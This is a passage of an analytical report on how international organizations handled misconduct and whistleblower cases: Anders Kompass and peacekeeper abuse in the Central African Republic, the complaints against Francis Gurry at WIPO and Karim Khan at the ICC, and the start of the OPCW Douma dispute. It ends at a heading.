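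Laker gave too little weight to what Lapointe wrote on the day she ordered the investigation. She wrote that "ignorance will not be an excuse" and that it was Kompass's duty to know the procedures and comply. Laker thought she might simply have been explaining why the matter warranted an investigation. But it was the investigators' job to determine whether Kompass had broken any procedure, and some of them worked for her.

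Laker also found it reasonable, in view of the press coverage, that Lapointe had bypassed the normal screening because the case was politically sensitive. But she gave the order on 9 April, and the *Guardian* article did not appear until 29 April.

Five months later, the panel severely criticized her conduct. This did not strictly contradict Laker, because he had asked whether the decision was so plainly unlawful that a court could step in early, while the panel asked whether she had used her authority properly. Under Laker's ruling, Kompass had to go through the investigation and could contest it only if it led to a decision against him.

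### Whom the panel blamed and whom it cleared

The panel concluded that the head of the human rights section in Bangui had deliberately kept the allegations quiet. Press accounts of its findings differ. IBTimes UK's *Panel blasts UN for failing to act on child sex abuse* reported that the panel had found an attempt by the High Commissioner, Zeid, to "cover up" the first accounts of abuse, but the panel made no such finding about him.

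Ban had asked the panel whether any senior official had abused their authority. The panel decided that abuse required an improper use of the official's position that was more serious than an error of judgement and harmed a person or the organization. Failing to act could count as abuse. The panel identified officials only by job title, but the holders of most of these posts are public knowledge.

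| Official | Abuse of authority? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Babacar Gaye, head of the UN mission | Yes | Repeatedly failed to act on the allegations |
| Head of the mission's human rights section | Yes | Obscured the allegations and did not look for other victims |
| Carman Lapointe, head of OIOS | Yes | Joined the meetings, then ordered the investigation alone and without proper screening |
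| Anders Kompass | No | UN policy and practice allowed him to inform France |
| Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, High Commissioner | No, but criticized | Only made requests, to officials senior enough to refuse |
| Susana Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff | No, but criticized | Only arranged a meeting |
| Joan Dubinsky, director of the Ethics Office | No, but criticized | Took no decision about the investigation |
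| Hervé Ladsous, head of peacekeeping | No | No evidence that he sought Kompass's resignation |
| A senior officer in Ban's office | No finding | Falsely said he had told the Deputy Secretary-General, but did not cause the main harm |

Ladsous is on the list because Kompass said Pansieri had told him that Ladsous also wanted him to leave. If true, this would have been highly damaging, since Ladsous was a former French diplomat. Pansieri and Ladsous both denied it, and the panel found no evidence for it. The panel separately criticized Ladsous's department for accepting troops with a record of serious abuses into the UN mission.

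The panel was lenient with Zeid. It found that he had prejudged Kompass's motives and put the independence of two offices at risk, but cleared him largely because Lapointe and the others were of comparable rank and could be expected to think for themselves. That is a fair reason to hold Lapointe responsible for her own decision, but it does not make Zeid's request proper.

The panel's reasoning about Dubinsky is also open to question. It said that she should have left the first meeting once its purpose was clear and refused to attend the second, but it concluded that no conflict of interest had materialized because Kompass never asked her office for protection. A staff member has little reason to ask for protection, however, after learning that the director of the Ethics Office has talked with his boss about disciplining him.

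Ban said that the report depicted an organization that had "failed to respond meaningfully" to crimes against children (UN News, 2015). A critic quoted in PassBlue's *Report Damns the UN for Its Response to Sex Abuse Cases* (2015) went further, saying that every part of the UN system had failed and that Ban should lose responsibility for the issue altogether.

By the time the report came out, two of the three officials it found to have abused their authority had left. Gaye had resigned in August, and Lapointe's term had ended. Because the head of OIOS serves only one term, a finding like this may come too late to affect the person who held the post.

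### Whether Kompass leaked the notes or did his job

Officials in the human rights office disagreed about whether Kompass had acted properly. Some told the panel that he had no authority to give a report on abuses to a government, and that he had broken the rules on protecting victims by leaving the names in. Others said that he had done what the office routinely does.

The panel mostly agreed with the second group. The office's manuals encourage "quiet diplomacy", in which staff raise abuses with governments informally, and allow staff to share confidential reports with people who need to know. Kompass's job description included informal meetings with government officials. UN human rights staff in several regions told the panel that they could not work effectively without such contacts. The panel found no sign that he had acted for personal gain.

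Kompass's decision to leave the boys' names in the interview notes is harder to defend. The boys were living in a camp near the soldiers they had accused, and he gave the notes to the government those soldiers served. The French had promised confidentiality, but only orally. The panel said that he should have got this promise in writing, and noted that UN staff do not usually share raw interview notes.

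It still considered the objection overstated. If the UN had believed that the disclosure endangered the boys, it would have moved them when it found out in August 2014, but it did nothing for nine months. This is strong evidence that concern for the boys did not drive the case against Kompass in 2015, but much weaker evidence that they were safe. UNICEF and the mission neglected them in every other respect, so their failure to act on this risk does not show that it was small. The head of the human rights section had cited possible retaliation by soldiers as a reason for secrecy.

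The detail in the notes probably helped. The officer's general warning to French commanders in May had no visible effect, while the full notes led to a criminal inquiry within about a week. The comparison is imperfect because she spoke to the soldiers' own officers, while Kompass went to diplomats. He might have achieved the same result by removing the boys' names and keeping the descriptions of the soldiers. But the investigators would eventually have needed the names, and getting them through official channels took a year.

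Zeid publicly maintained that Kompass had done "the right thing wrongly", according to IRIN's *Top UN whistleblower resigns, citing impunity and lack of accountability*. The panel took a similar view of the unredacted names. But that does not justify Zeid's request for Kompass's resignation, since an official who does the right thing in the wrong way might deserve a reprimand or clearer instructions. Bea Edwards of the Government Accountability Project told IRIN that Zeid still would not admit that Kompass had acted appropriately or that his own response was retaliatory. The panel made no finding of retaliation.

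### Whether he was a whistleblower

The press called Kompass a whistleblower, and according to Pansieri he used the word himself when she asked him to resign. But in his written statement that March he did not claim to be one. He said he had carried out his duties and told his supervisor.

This was probably his best defence, because the rule against retaliation fitted his case badly. The version then in force covered only reports about UN staff, and the French soldiers were not UN staff. Even under the 2017 rule, Kompass might have failed the test for reports to a government. He had had the notes for only a week or two, so he could not claim to have waited six months for an answer, and would have had to argue that someone would otherwise hide the evidence. The mission buried the allegations in its reports, which gives that argument some force, but an official deciding whether to contact a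 government could not have been sure that it would succeed.

Dubinsky was invited to the meetings because Kompass might claim whistleblower protection, but by attending them she made it harder for her office to assess such a claim impartially.

### What followed

The UN exonerated Kompass in January 2016, and he announced his resignation that June, according to *UN official who exposed child sex abuse by peacekeepers resigns* (Samuels, 2016). *UN whistleblower quits over peacekeeper rape ‘impunity’* (Millennium Post, 2016) reported that he objected to "the complete impunity" of those who had abused their authority and to senior officials' unwillingness to express any regret. In *The ethical failure*, an article published that month, Kompass (2016) recalled that he had worked for the UN for nearly 20 years when he reported the abuse. He had encountered massacres and torture in that time, but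 he singled out an eight-year-old's account of abuse by peacekeepers as one he wished he had never had to read.

In January 2018, investigating judges in Paris dismissed the French case without charging anyone. Prosecutors had recommended dismissal the year before because the children's accounts had changed over time and did not support charges against particular soldiers, but the prosecutors did not rule out that abuse had taken place. French investigators had first interviewed the boys in June 2015, a year after the UN did. An earlier start might have produced clearer evidence, but nobody can know whether it would have led to a conviction.

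In early 2016 Ban appointed a special coordinator on sexual abuse by peacekeepers, though not inside the human rights office as the panel had recommended. The UN also set up a trust fund for victims' services, and in 2017 Guterres appointed the first advocate for victims' rights. In March 2016 the Security Council endorsed Ban's plan to send home whole units if there was credible evidence of widespread or systematic abuse. That measure applies to troops under UN command, so it would not have covered the French soldiers in Bangui. For forces outside UN command, the Council only urged governments to prevent abuse and investigate allegations.

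The panel also wanted written rules on how senior officials should deal with OIOS, the Ethics Office and other independent offices. The committee that advises the General Assembly on OIOS had already proposed similar rules for OIOS alone. Such rules could have given Lapointe and Dubinsky an easy reason to decline the invitation in Turin.

In July 2025, OIOS audited the support available to survivors of abuse by peacekeepers in the Central African Republic. Even a simple check on that support in 2014, such as a call to the charity, could have revealed that the boys had received two hours of interviews and paperwork instead of medical care.

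## Complaints against the heads of WIPO and the International Criminal Court

Ban could order an outside review of the Kompass case because nearly everyone who might be criticized worked for him. When the accused is the executive head, nobody inside the organization has that authority. The oversight office usually reports to the executive head, who often controls its budget and has the final say on discipline. An investigation report would therefore go to the accused, and most of the witnesses would work for them.

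Complaints against an executive head therefore fall to the member states. Someone acting for them has to open the case, find investigators and decide what to do with the result. Diplomats seldom have experience of this, and their governments chose the head. Governments that campaigned for the winner may be slow to believe a complaint, and those that backed a rival may believe it too quickly.

In 2006 a press adviser at the International Criminal Court (ICC) accused Luis Moreno Ocampo, the court's first Prosecutor, of sexual misconduct towards a journalist in South Africa. A panel of the court's judges rejected the complaint as unfounded. Moreno Ocampo then dismissed the adviser, but the ILO's tribunal set the dismissal aside in 2008. *Process on trial* (Mwende, 2026) reports that Moreno Ocampo never faced disciplinary proceedings. Even if the judges were right about the complaint, he should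 not have kept the power to decide what happened to the adviser.

### DNA samples, computers and a contract at WIPO

Francis Gurry, an Australian lawyer, ran the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) from 2008 to 2020. The Geneva-based agency handles international patent and trademark applications. Gurry faced allegations about secret DNA tests on staff, computers for North Korea and Iran, and a contract for an acquaintance's company. He denied wrongdoing.

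The DNA tests date from 2008, when Gurry was a senior WIPO official and a candidate for the top post. Anonymous letters had accused him of misconduct. Someone took personal items, such as dental floss and lip balm, from several employees' offices without their consent, and the Swiss authorities tested the items to find out who had written the letters. Gurry's accusers believed he was responsible.

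WIPO had sent the computers to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran as technical assistance, and the shipments became public in 2012. Outside experts who reviewed the shipments at WIPO's request were highly critical of them, although the Security Council's sanctions committees did not treat them as violations. Miranda Brown, a former Australian diplomat who was Gurry's strategic adviser, had objected to the shipments. She left WIPO later in 2012 and said that retaliation had forced her out.

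In April 2014 James Pooley, an American lawyer and WIPO's deputy director general responsible for patents, filed a complaint accusing Gurry of involvement in the DNA tests and of steering a contract to the acquaintance's company. He took it to the member states' representatives because WIPO's own investigators worked under Gurry. The following month, member states confirmed Gurry for a second six-year term.

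### How member states closed the Gurry case

OIOS normally investigates the UN Secretariat, which does not include WIPO, but it took on the case in 2015 and finished its report in February 2016. It found no evidence that Gurry had taken part in collecting the DNA samples, though it saw strong signs that he had an interest in the results. It also concluded that he had breached procurement rules by influencing the award of the contract. It asked the chair of WIPO's General Assembly to consider appropriate action.

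The report went to the chair, a Colombian ambassador, but not to the other governments, which asked for it for months before seeing a redacted version. That version also reached the press. In October 2016 the member states closed the case without disciplining Gurry, and he served out his term.

That outcome may have been defensible, because one irregular contract does not necessarily justify dismissing an executive head, and OIOS had not established the more disturbing allegation about the DNA. But most of the governments could not read the evidence for much of the time they were supposed to be weighing it. The decision also left other complaints unsettled, and *WIPO Upgrades Its Whistleblower Policy* (New, 2017) reports that several current and former employees were still waiting for an outcome a year later.

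### The US funding condition

The United States had meanwhile tried to use money to improve whistleblower protection. Its spending law for 2015 required the government to withhold 15 per cent of its contribution to any UN body unless the Secretary of State reported that the body was following best practice. Schaefer (2017), in *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that the policy had to meet best practice in five areas:

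- protection for internal reports and lawful public disclosures
- the burden of proof
- time limits for reporting retaliation
- access to independent adjudication, including external arbitration
- remedies that undo the effects of proven retaliation

By April 2017 the United States had withheld money only from WIPO. John Kerry, who was Secretary of State until that January, had reported that every other UN organization met the standard. Schaefer objects that none of them offered external arbitration, so Kerry should have failed them all. He seems to be right on the text of the law. Brown had asked for arbitration in 2015, in a later dispute with the UN human rights office, and the Secretary-General's office replied that it had no legal basis to agree. The General Assembly had created the tribunals but had not provided for arbitration.

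This reply shows a weakness in the condition, since Congress was threatening to penalize the Secretariat for something that only member states, including the United States, could change. A Secretary of State who applied the law strictly would have had to cut funding across the UN system every year until the Assembly changed its position. Kerry was probably lenient to avoid this, but his leniency gave other organizations reason to think they had little to fear.

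WIPO was also unusually hard to pressure financially, because more than 90 per cent of its income comes from fees that companies and inventors pay for patent and trademark services, and little comes from member states. Losing 15 per cent of one state's contribution therefore had little effect on its budget, and the main harm was embarrassment.

The condition is part of an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress included similar language for 2016, 2017 and several later years. The Secretary of State can release the money by certifying that a body complies.

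### WIPO's 2017 policy

Pressure from its own member states probably mattered more to WIPO. At their 2016 assembly, they asked for a new whistleblower policy, partly because of the complaints about Gurry, and WIPO had one by October 2017. Under the old policy, WIPO could defeat a retaliation complaint by showing that it would more likely than not have taken the same action anyway. It now needs clear and convincing evidence. If the ethics office rejects a complaint, the staff member can ask an outside agency to review the decision.

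WIPO staff can report misconduct to the chair of the Coordination Committee, the group of member states that oversees personnel matters, instead of to the director general or the oversight office. A complainant who has not received a written update on the case from the head of oversight within six months can also take it to the chair. In 2018, WIPO was one of the few organizations whose channel for complaints about the executive head satisfied the JIU.

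One gap remained in the rules for a director general with a conflict of interest. The director general can step aside from a case and, after notifying the committee's chair, name an "appropriate" employee to act instead. The Government Accountability Project and WIPO's staff council pointed out that the director general could choose someone friendly. By contrast, if the chief ethics officer steps aside, the complainant must agree to the replacement. WIPO could have applied the same rule to the director general or let the committee's chair choose the replacement.

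The new policy did not apply to past cases, so it did nothing for the people whose complaints had led to it.

### The first report about Karim Khan

The ICC was better placed than WIPO to investigate a complaint against one of its leaders. Its oversight office, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, reports to the Assembly of States Parties, the governing body made up of the court's 125 member states. The Assembly also elects the Prosecutor, who runs a separate part of the court. He decides disciplinary cases against staff in that part, but has no such power over the oversight mechanism.

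Karim Khan, a British barrister, became the court's Prosecutor in 2021. On 3 May 2024 a third party told the court's Independent Oversight Mechanism that he had behaved improperly towards a woman on his staff. When the mechanism contacted her, she declined to make a formal complaint, even when it suggested an outside investigator, and would neither confirm nor deny the allegation. The mechanism decided no investigation was necessary "at this stage" and recommended measures to protect both of them, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Annual report of the Head of the Independent Oversight Mechanism* (2024).

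The president of the Assembly of States Parties, the Finnish diplomat Päivi Kaukoranta, defended this in October, after the allegations had reached the press. She said in the *President of the ASP statement on alleged misconduct* that the mechanism follows a "victims-centered approach" and seeks an alleged victim's consent before it investigates. But the court's harassment rules, as the mechanism itself quoted them, only required it to "first seek the views" of the person affected, not to obtain her consent.

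The mechanism had good reasons to respect her wishes. An investigation might have exposed her against her will, and without her account there would have been little direct evidence of anything that happened in private. But she worked for the man, so her silence was weak evidence that nothing had happened. Whoever reported the matter had presumably seen something or heard it from her, and the mechanism could have recorded their accounts while memories were fresh.

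She may also have been protecting the court. *What next for the International Criminal Court after ouster of its prosecutor?*, an article by the director of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, says she reportedly feared the court's opponents would exploit a complaint. Seventeen days after the first report, Khan announced that he was seeking arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, its defence minister, Yoav Gallant, and leaders of Hamas.

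The mechanism could pursue senior officials when it had willing witnesses. Between late 2022 and January 2024, it interviewed more than 50 people about an elected official accused of bullying in an anonymous complaint, and it upheld some of the allegations. A second elected official refused to answer its questions and ended the interview abruptly. That official also approached a person affected by the bullying, who felt intimidated and considered withdrawing. The mechanism asked the court to keep the official away from witnesses, but the rules did not allow this. The official later received a written reprimand.

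### Why the case went to OIOS

On 28 October 2024, four days after the allegations became public, Khan himself asked the mechanism to investigate. The mechanism did not reopen the case, but told the Bureau, the 21-member executive committee of the Assembly of States Parties, that it had no objection to an outside investigation if the woman wanted one. In November the Assembly announced that it would seek one, citing the mechanism's approach to victims and "perceptions of possible and future conflicts of interest".

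Kaukoranta did not say what the conflicts were. One apparent conflict was that the mechanism would have been revisiting its own earlier decision not to investigate. The woman had also refused to work with it. These are reasonable grounds for bringing in someone else, but the rules did not yet provide for it. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev (2026) argue in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* that the use of OIOS had no statutory basis and bypassed the office that the Assembly had created for such cases.

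OIOS investigated for about 13 months. Khan stayed in his post for the first six, with authority over many of the people the investigators might want to interview. He went on leave in May 2025, and his two deputies took over. In December OIOS delivered a report of about 150 pages, with more than 5,000 pages of supporting material.

The report is confidential, but the press obtained copies. According to the *Guardian*, OIOS found evidence that supported the woman's account and recommended that the court consider action. ABC News' *A sexual misconduct probe against ICC's chief prosecutor says he engaged in* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the report as finding evidence that Khan had "nonconsensual sexual contact" with her in his office, at his home and on a mission. A second woman has made similar allegations about her time working for him as an intern. Khan denies both women's allegations.

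### Three judges with no witnesses to hear

The Bureau had decided in June 2025 to send the report to three outside judges: Leona Theron of South Africa, Paul Lemmens of Belgium and Seymour Panton of Jamaica. They were to advise whether the facts in the report amounted to misconduct under the court's rules. They could not investigate, and their advice was not binding.

In March 2026 the panel unanimously concluded that the findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty". Khan's supporters called this an exoneration. But the panel also reportedly said that it could not determine whether the misconduct had taken place, because too many factual disputes remained open. *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor*, which the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) published in June 2026 with five other groups, argues that a panel's advice does not clear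 anyone if the panel could not determine what happened. These groups sympathize with the complainant, but the panel's reported statement supports them on this point.

The panel had assessed the report using the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. This choice was understandable because the ILO's tribunal uses the same standard in disciplinary cases, and Khan might appeal there. FIDH questions whether the panel should have applied any standard of proof, since it was supposed to classify facts that OIOS had already established. That argument works only if OIOS had established the facts, which requires more than finding evidence that supports an account.

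Karnavas (2026), in *Institutional Protection and Investigative Failure*, blames the division of labour. OIOS had a mandate to find facts but not to judge the case. It did not assess whether witnesses were credible, and the panel could not repair this or other gaps in OIOS's work. Each body could reasonably expect another to assess credibility.

Khan's lawyers had anticipated this problem. In July 2025 they asked for an oral hearing at which judges could question witnesses, but the Assembly's leadership did not grant one. James Eadie, a British barrister working for Khan's team, advised in November that investigators should only collect evidence and let judges decide the facts. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch who supported Khan's removal, complained that OIOS had shirked its duty to make findings, which forced the panel to "rule on a void". Eadie and Roth disagreed about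 who should make the findings, but a hearing would have met both objections. It would have been hard on the complainant, though judges can limit this by controlling the questions and keeping the accused out of the room.

A hearing might still not have settled the matter. In a separate opinion, Lemmens reportedly doubted that the evidence could ever meet the criminal standard, because the accounts contradicted each other and nobody else had witnessed the alleged acts. Under the lower standard applied by the UN's tribunals, the organization can dismiss an employee for misconduct on clear and convincing evidence, so the same evidence might have been enough to dismiss a senior UN official.

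### The Bureau's decision

The Bureau voted on 1 April to continue the case. It took written submissions from Khan and the complainant in May, and on 8 June it suspended him on full pay and referred the case to the full Assembly. On 19 June the regulator of barristers in England and Wales temporarily suspended his licence to practise, in a process independent of the court.

Reuters' *ICC oversight body recommends firing chief prosecutor behind Netanyahu warrants* (2026) describes the Bureau's confidential 27-page decision. The Bureau found beyond reasonable doubt that Khan had engaged in a sexual relationship with the woman from March 2023. It held that such a relationship "could never be appropriate" given his power over her, and recommended his removal for serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty.

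The Bureau thus used the same standard of proof as the judges but seems to have based its decision on a narrower claim. Although it quoted the UN finding of non-consensual contact, it did not need to resolve what had happened between the two on each occasion if the imbalance of power made any sexual relationship serious misconduct. That rule is sensible for a workplace, but it does not settle the dispute entirely. Khan contests the findings, and the evidence of a relationship still depended partly on whom the diplomats believed, though they had not questioned either person at a hearing.

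The rules let the Bureau recommend removal even when a panel has advised that there was no misconduct, as FIDH points out. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev also read the rules as allowing this, provided that the Bureau gives its reasons. Cyril Laucci, a defence lawyer at the court, argued in a blog post that the procedure provided for no further step once the panel had found no misconduct (Laucci (2026)), but the rules do not support this.

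Laucci's argument is stronger when he calls the procedure improvised. The Assembly adopted the rules for it on 5 December 2025, more than a year into the case. Khan was the first person they applied to, and the governments that wrote them would also judge him. But the Assembly adopted them six days before it received the OIOS report, which suggests that it did not write them to fit the findings.

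### The vote of 24 July

Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev expected the Assembly to vote twice. The first vote, on whether Khan had committed serious misconduct, would need two-thirds of the states present and voting. If it passed, a second vote on removal would need an absolute majority of all member states, or 63. Shortly before the session, Middle East Eye reported that the Bureau had merged the two into a single vote. A motion by Sierra Leone that would have made removal harder failed, according to PBS's *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*.

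The states then voted by secret ballot, and 82 of the 125 supported a decision that found serious misconduct by Khan and removed him from office. He was the court's first chief prosecutor to be removed.

The change in procedure could have affected the result. Khan's opponents had 82 votes, enough for two-thirds if no more than 123 states voted. If all 125 had voted, they would have needed 84. Some governments might also have voted differently on separate questions. Under the two-step procedure, a state that believed Khan had behaved badly but wanted a milder penalty, such as a reprimand, could have said so. In a single vote, it had to choose between removing him and appearing to excuse him.

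The ballot was secret, so no government had to explain its choice. This shielded smaller states from pressure by either side, which was a concern, but it also means that nobody can tell how many governments based their votes on the evidence.

### Khan's objections and the chances of an appeal

Khan's lawyers say he never had a fair chance to be heard and that states defied the independent judges who had examined the whole file. They also object that the Assembly rewrote the rules to his disadvantage and kept him from addressing the session, according to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026).

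Khan's exclusion from the session is the hardest part of the process to defend. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev had argued in June that he should be able to make his case to all the states that would vote, since only 21 of them sat on the Bureau. The Assembly met in New York, where every member state has a mission to the UN. Khan could not have gone there anyway, because the US government had barred him from entering the country, according to the ABA Journal's *Top prosecutor for International Criminal Court ousted following sexual misconduct investigation*. The Assembly could easily have let him speak by video link or send a written statement to every delegation.

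It is also unclear how much of the file the voting states had read. The rules entitled them to the investigation report, the underlying evidence and the panel's advice. But when the OIOS report first arrived, states outside the Bureau received only a summary. Khan's lead counsel, Sareta Ashraph, claimed that the summary made the investigators sound more certain than they were because it drew on a general overview instead of the report's findings.

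Kaukoranta declared the matter closed after the vote. Khan's lawyers said he would challenge the decision "through all available legal mechanisms". The obvious place to bring a challenge is the ILO's tribunal, but it may not have jurisdiction. The court's treaty provides no appeal against removal, and the staff rules that give access to the tribunal do not cover elected officials. However, the tribunal has heard complaints from ICC judges about their terms of appointment, and it has deliberately not decided whether a Prosecutor could rely on the treaty's rules on removal.

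Before the vote, a judge named Koroma wrote an opinion predicting that Khan would probably win an appeal and be entitled to reinstatement and compensation, according to a Middle East Eye article reposted by the Lemkin Institute. Reinstatement would be very awkward if the court had elected a new Prosecutor by then. In March 2023, more than a year before it received the harassment report about Khan, the oversight mechanism raised the possibility that a tribunal could overrule the Assembly of States Parties, according to the Assembly's record of the meeting. Member states did not settle the question before the complaint against Khan arose, so any answer now will look like a verdict on him.

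### Comparing the two cases

| | Gurry, WIPO | Khan, ICC |
|---|---|---|
| From formal report to outcome | 30 months | Nearly 27 months |
| Investigator | OIOS | OIOS |
| Standard of proof for the final decision | None announced | Beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Bureau |
| Who could read the UN report | The chair, later other states in redacted form | The Bureau in full, other states at first in summary |
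| Position during the case | Stayed in office | On leave after a year, then suspended |
| Outcome | Closed without discipline | Removed |

Both cases took more than two years, although neither required investigators to trace money through several countries or examine years of accounts. Much of the delay came from governments deciding what to do. At the ICC, six months passed between the first report and the decision to call in OIOS, and another seven between the OIOS report and the vote. A standing procedure that named an investigator in advance could have prevented most of the first delay and some of the second.

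Confidentiality is supposed to protect complainants and the accused, but it failed in both organizations. Leaks gave the public selected parts of the evidence while many of the governments responsible for the decision lacked the full text. The parties could then argue over documents that hardly anyone could check. Member states could have released a redacted report to every government at the same time, with a summary that both sides had seen and could comment on.

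The United States pushed for accountability at WIPO by holding a congressional hearing in February 2016 and withholding money. At the ICC, it was trying to break the court. It had imposed sanctions on Khan and other officials over the warrants against Israeli leaders, and eleven days before the vote Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the court "brick by brick if necessary". Khan's lawyers called the allegations part of an orchestrated campaign against him. The US campaign is evidence that powerful people wanted Khan gone, but not that the woman was lying. FIDH found no public evidence that the staff who raised the allegations had acted for anyone else, and the warrants remained in force after Khan left.

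That pressure made a fair hearing more valuable. Governments risked appearing to give in to Washington if they voted to remove Khan, or to sacrifice an employee to save the warrants if they voted to keep him. If judges had heard the witnesses and given reasons, governments could have cited a non-political basis for their votes.

The complainants did badly in both cases, even though one of the two executive heads lost his job. Pooley left WIPO when his term ended in 2014. Brown moved to the UN human rights office, where she told the US government and Congress about the abuse of children in the Central African Republic. Schaefer reports that the human rights office let her contract end while she was on sick leave and that the UN's Ethics Office denied her protection.

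At the ICC, the woman went on leave, and before the vote she spoke publicly about her distress and her fears for her career. Private intelligence firms in London had spent months collecting personal information about her and her family, apparently looking for a link to Israel, and reportedly found none. The *Guardian* described the operation as linked to Qatar. The operation also reportedly targeted Kaukoranta and one of the deputy prosecutors. Dutch police are investigating.

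Two of her colleagues had reported her allegations after she confided in them, and the *New York Times* wrote that OIOS had found evidence that Khan retaliated against them. He denies mistreating anyone. A committee of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA) also raised the retaliation claims in a statement in April 2026. The Bureau did not uphold the claims, and *President of ICC oversight body confirms no finding of retaliation by Khan* (Asem, 2026) reports a letter about this that Kaukoranta sent to member states in July, shortly before the vote. The removal therefore did not settle whether the two colleagues had suffered retaliation for reporting, which matters more to potential whistleblowers than the sexual misconduct finding does.

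The court also has not said publicly whether it considers the woman a victim of harassment. The ILO's tribunal treats that as a separate question from whether to discipline the accused, because the answer determines what the employer owes the person harmed. FIDH could not identify anyone at the court who had taken responsibility for deciding that question. The court has created an ombudsman's office, where she might have discussed her options confidentially before anyone opened a case, but as of July 2026 it had not published a way to contact the office.

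## The dispute over the Douma report at the chemical weapons inspectorate

Unlike the complaints about Gurry and Khan, which concerned their conduct, the dispute at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began when two inspectors challenged a scientific finding. They said the organization had left important evidence out of its report on a suspected chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma, and the OPCW accused them of mishandling secrets. Whether the attack was real and whether the OPCW treated the inspectors properly are separate questions, but many people on both sides assume that if the attack was real, the inspectors must have been treated properly, or that if they were treated badly, the attack must have been staged.

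### The OPCW and its secrets

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its 193 member states meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties, and a smaller Executive Council supervises the organization between meetings. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and verify the destruction of stockpiles.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to look into reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A separate team run jointly with the UN assigned blame until November 2017, when Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. Member states voted in June 2018 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself, and it created the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

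States admit inspectors to factories and military sites on the understanding that the inspectors will keep what they see secret. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) sets out the rules for confidential information, which is classified as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Staff can share it only with colleagues who need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them even after they leave. In Syria the rules also protected witnesses, who could have faced reprisals if the government had learned their names.

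Only the Director-General can authorize an exception. A staff member who thinks the organization has published a misleading report would therefore have to ask the official responsible for that report for permission to disclose the evidence.

### From the attack to the final report

The attack took place on 7 April 2018, during a government offensive to retake Douma from rebels. The OPCW later put the death toll at 43. The United States, Britain and France blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and fired missiles at Syrian targets a week after the attack, before inspectors had reached the site. Syria and Russia said the attack was faked.

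Chlorine use is hard to prove because the gas disperses quickly and many of the compounds it leaves behind can also come from bleach or other ordinary sources. The inspectors first visited one of the sites two weeks after the attack and never examined the bodies. They could study two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace above a hole in the concrete and the other on a bed in a different building, under a hole in the roof.

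Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, wrote most of the first draft report. He worked from the command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training required for fieldwork. His draft ran to more than 100 pages and left the main questions open. Senior officials prepared a shorter version, and Whelan protested by email in June that it misrepresented the findings. The OPCW revised the shorter version and published it in July as a 34-page interim report, which listed traces of chlorinated compounds but no nerve agent. According to the OPCW, Whelan confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to the interim report.

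Whelan left when his contract expired at the end of August. The mission published its final report on 1 March 2019 and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

### The leaks

Ian Henderson, an engineer and former team leader, had also been at the Damascus command post and helped the mission measure and process the cylinders. He then wrote his own study, concluding that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics and activists who dispute the chemical attacks, published his assessment online. The OPCW suspended him two days later, shortly before his contract was due to end.

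Whelan went public that October under the name "Alex". He presented his evidence in Brussels to a panel assembled by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks, and the panel said it was convinced. WikiLeaks began publishing internal emails and drafts about a month later. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) points out that nobody outside could check Whelan's claims in the meantime. The article is on Al-Bab, a site run by the journalist Brian Whitaker, a long-standing critic of the two inspectors. Press accounts reported Whelan as saying that his draft described a "non chemical-related event". The draft listed that as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

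### What the inspectors said was missing

The inspectors' objections concerned the cylinders, the chemical traces and the way the victims died.

The OPCW responded to Henderson's analysis of the cylinders by saying that he was not a member of the mission and had not seen all its evidence. In late 2018 the mission had consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Their work, which used computer models, supported the view that the cylinders had fallen from a height. This is a good reason to prefer the official analysis to Henderson's.

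The OPCW's explanation for not mentioning his study at all was weaker. Al-Bab (2019) reported that the organization said the study pointed towards who was to blame, which was outside the mission's mandate, and passed it to the new identification team. But the mission had asked three experts how the cylinders had landed, so it could also have addressed a colleague's contrary answer to the same question.

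Whelan (2026) says that the levels of trichlorophenols, a group of chlorinated compounds, were no higher than would be expected in the natural environment. His objection has some force, because finding a compound that is common everywhere proves little. However, the mission relied on a wider set of by-products, and much of its laboratory work took place after he had left.

The third and most serious objection concerns the toxicology. In June 2018 Whelan and several colleagues travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists. According to Maté (2026), a journalist who has campaigned for the inspectors, the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. Many victims had foam around their mouths and noses and seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, whereas chlorine usually kills slowly enough for people to try to escape. One OPCW official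 wrote in notes that the experts had raised the possibility of a staged attack.

Whelan's draft included this opinion, but the final report mentioned neither the opinion nor the trip. The OPCW has since confirmed the omission in its defence against Whelan before the ILO's tribunal, stating that information from toxicology experts, classified as Highly Protected, "was not included in the Final Report". Maté calls this an admission of censorship, but the statement gives no reason for the omission.

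The omission was still a mistake. The final report did not identify what had killed the victims, and it acknowledged that investigators could not link their symptoms to a specific chemical. Readers would have learned much more if it had also said that some experts had rejected chlorine as the cause and explained why the mission disagreed. It could have done so without naming the experts.

### The 2023 report and the evidence since Assad fell

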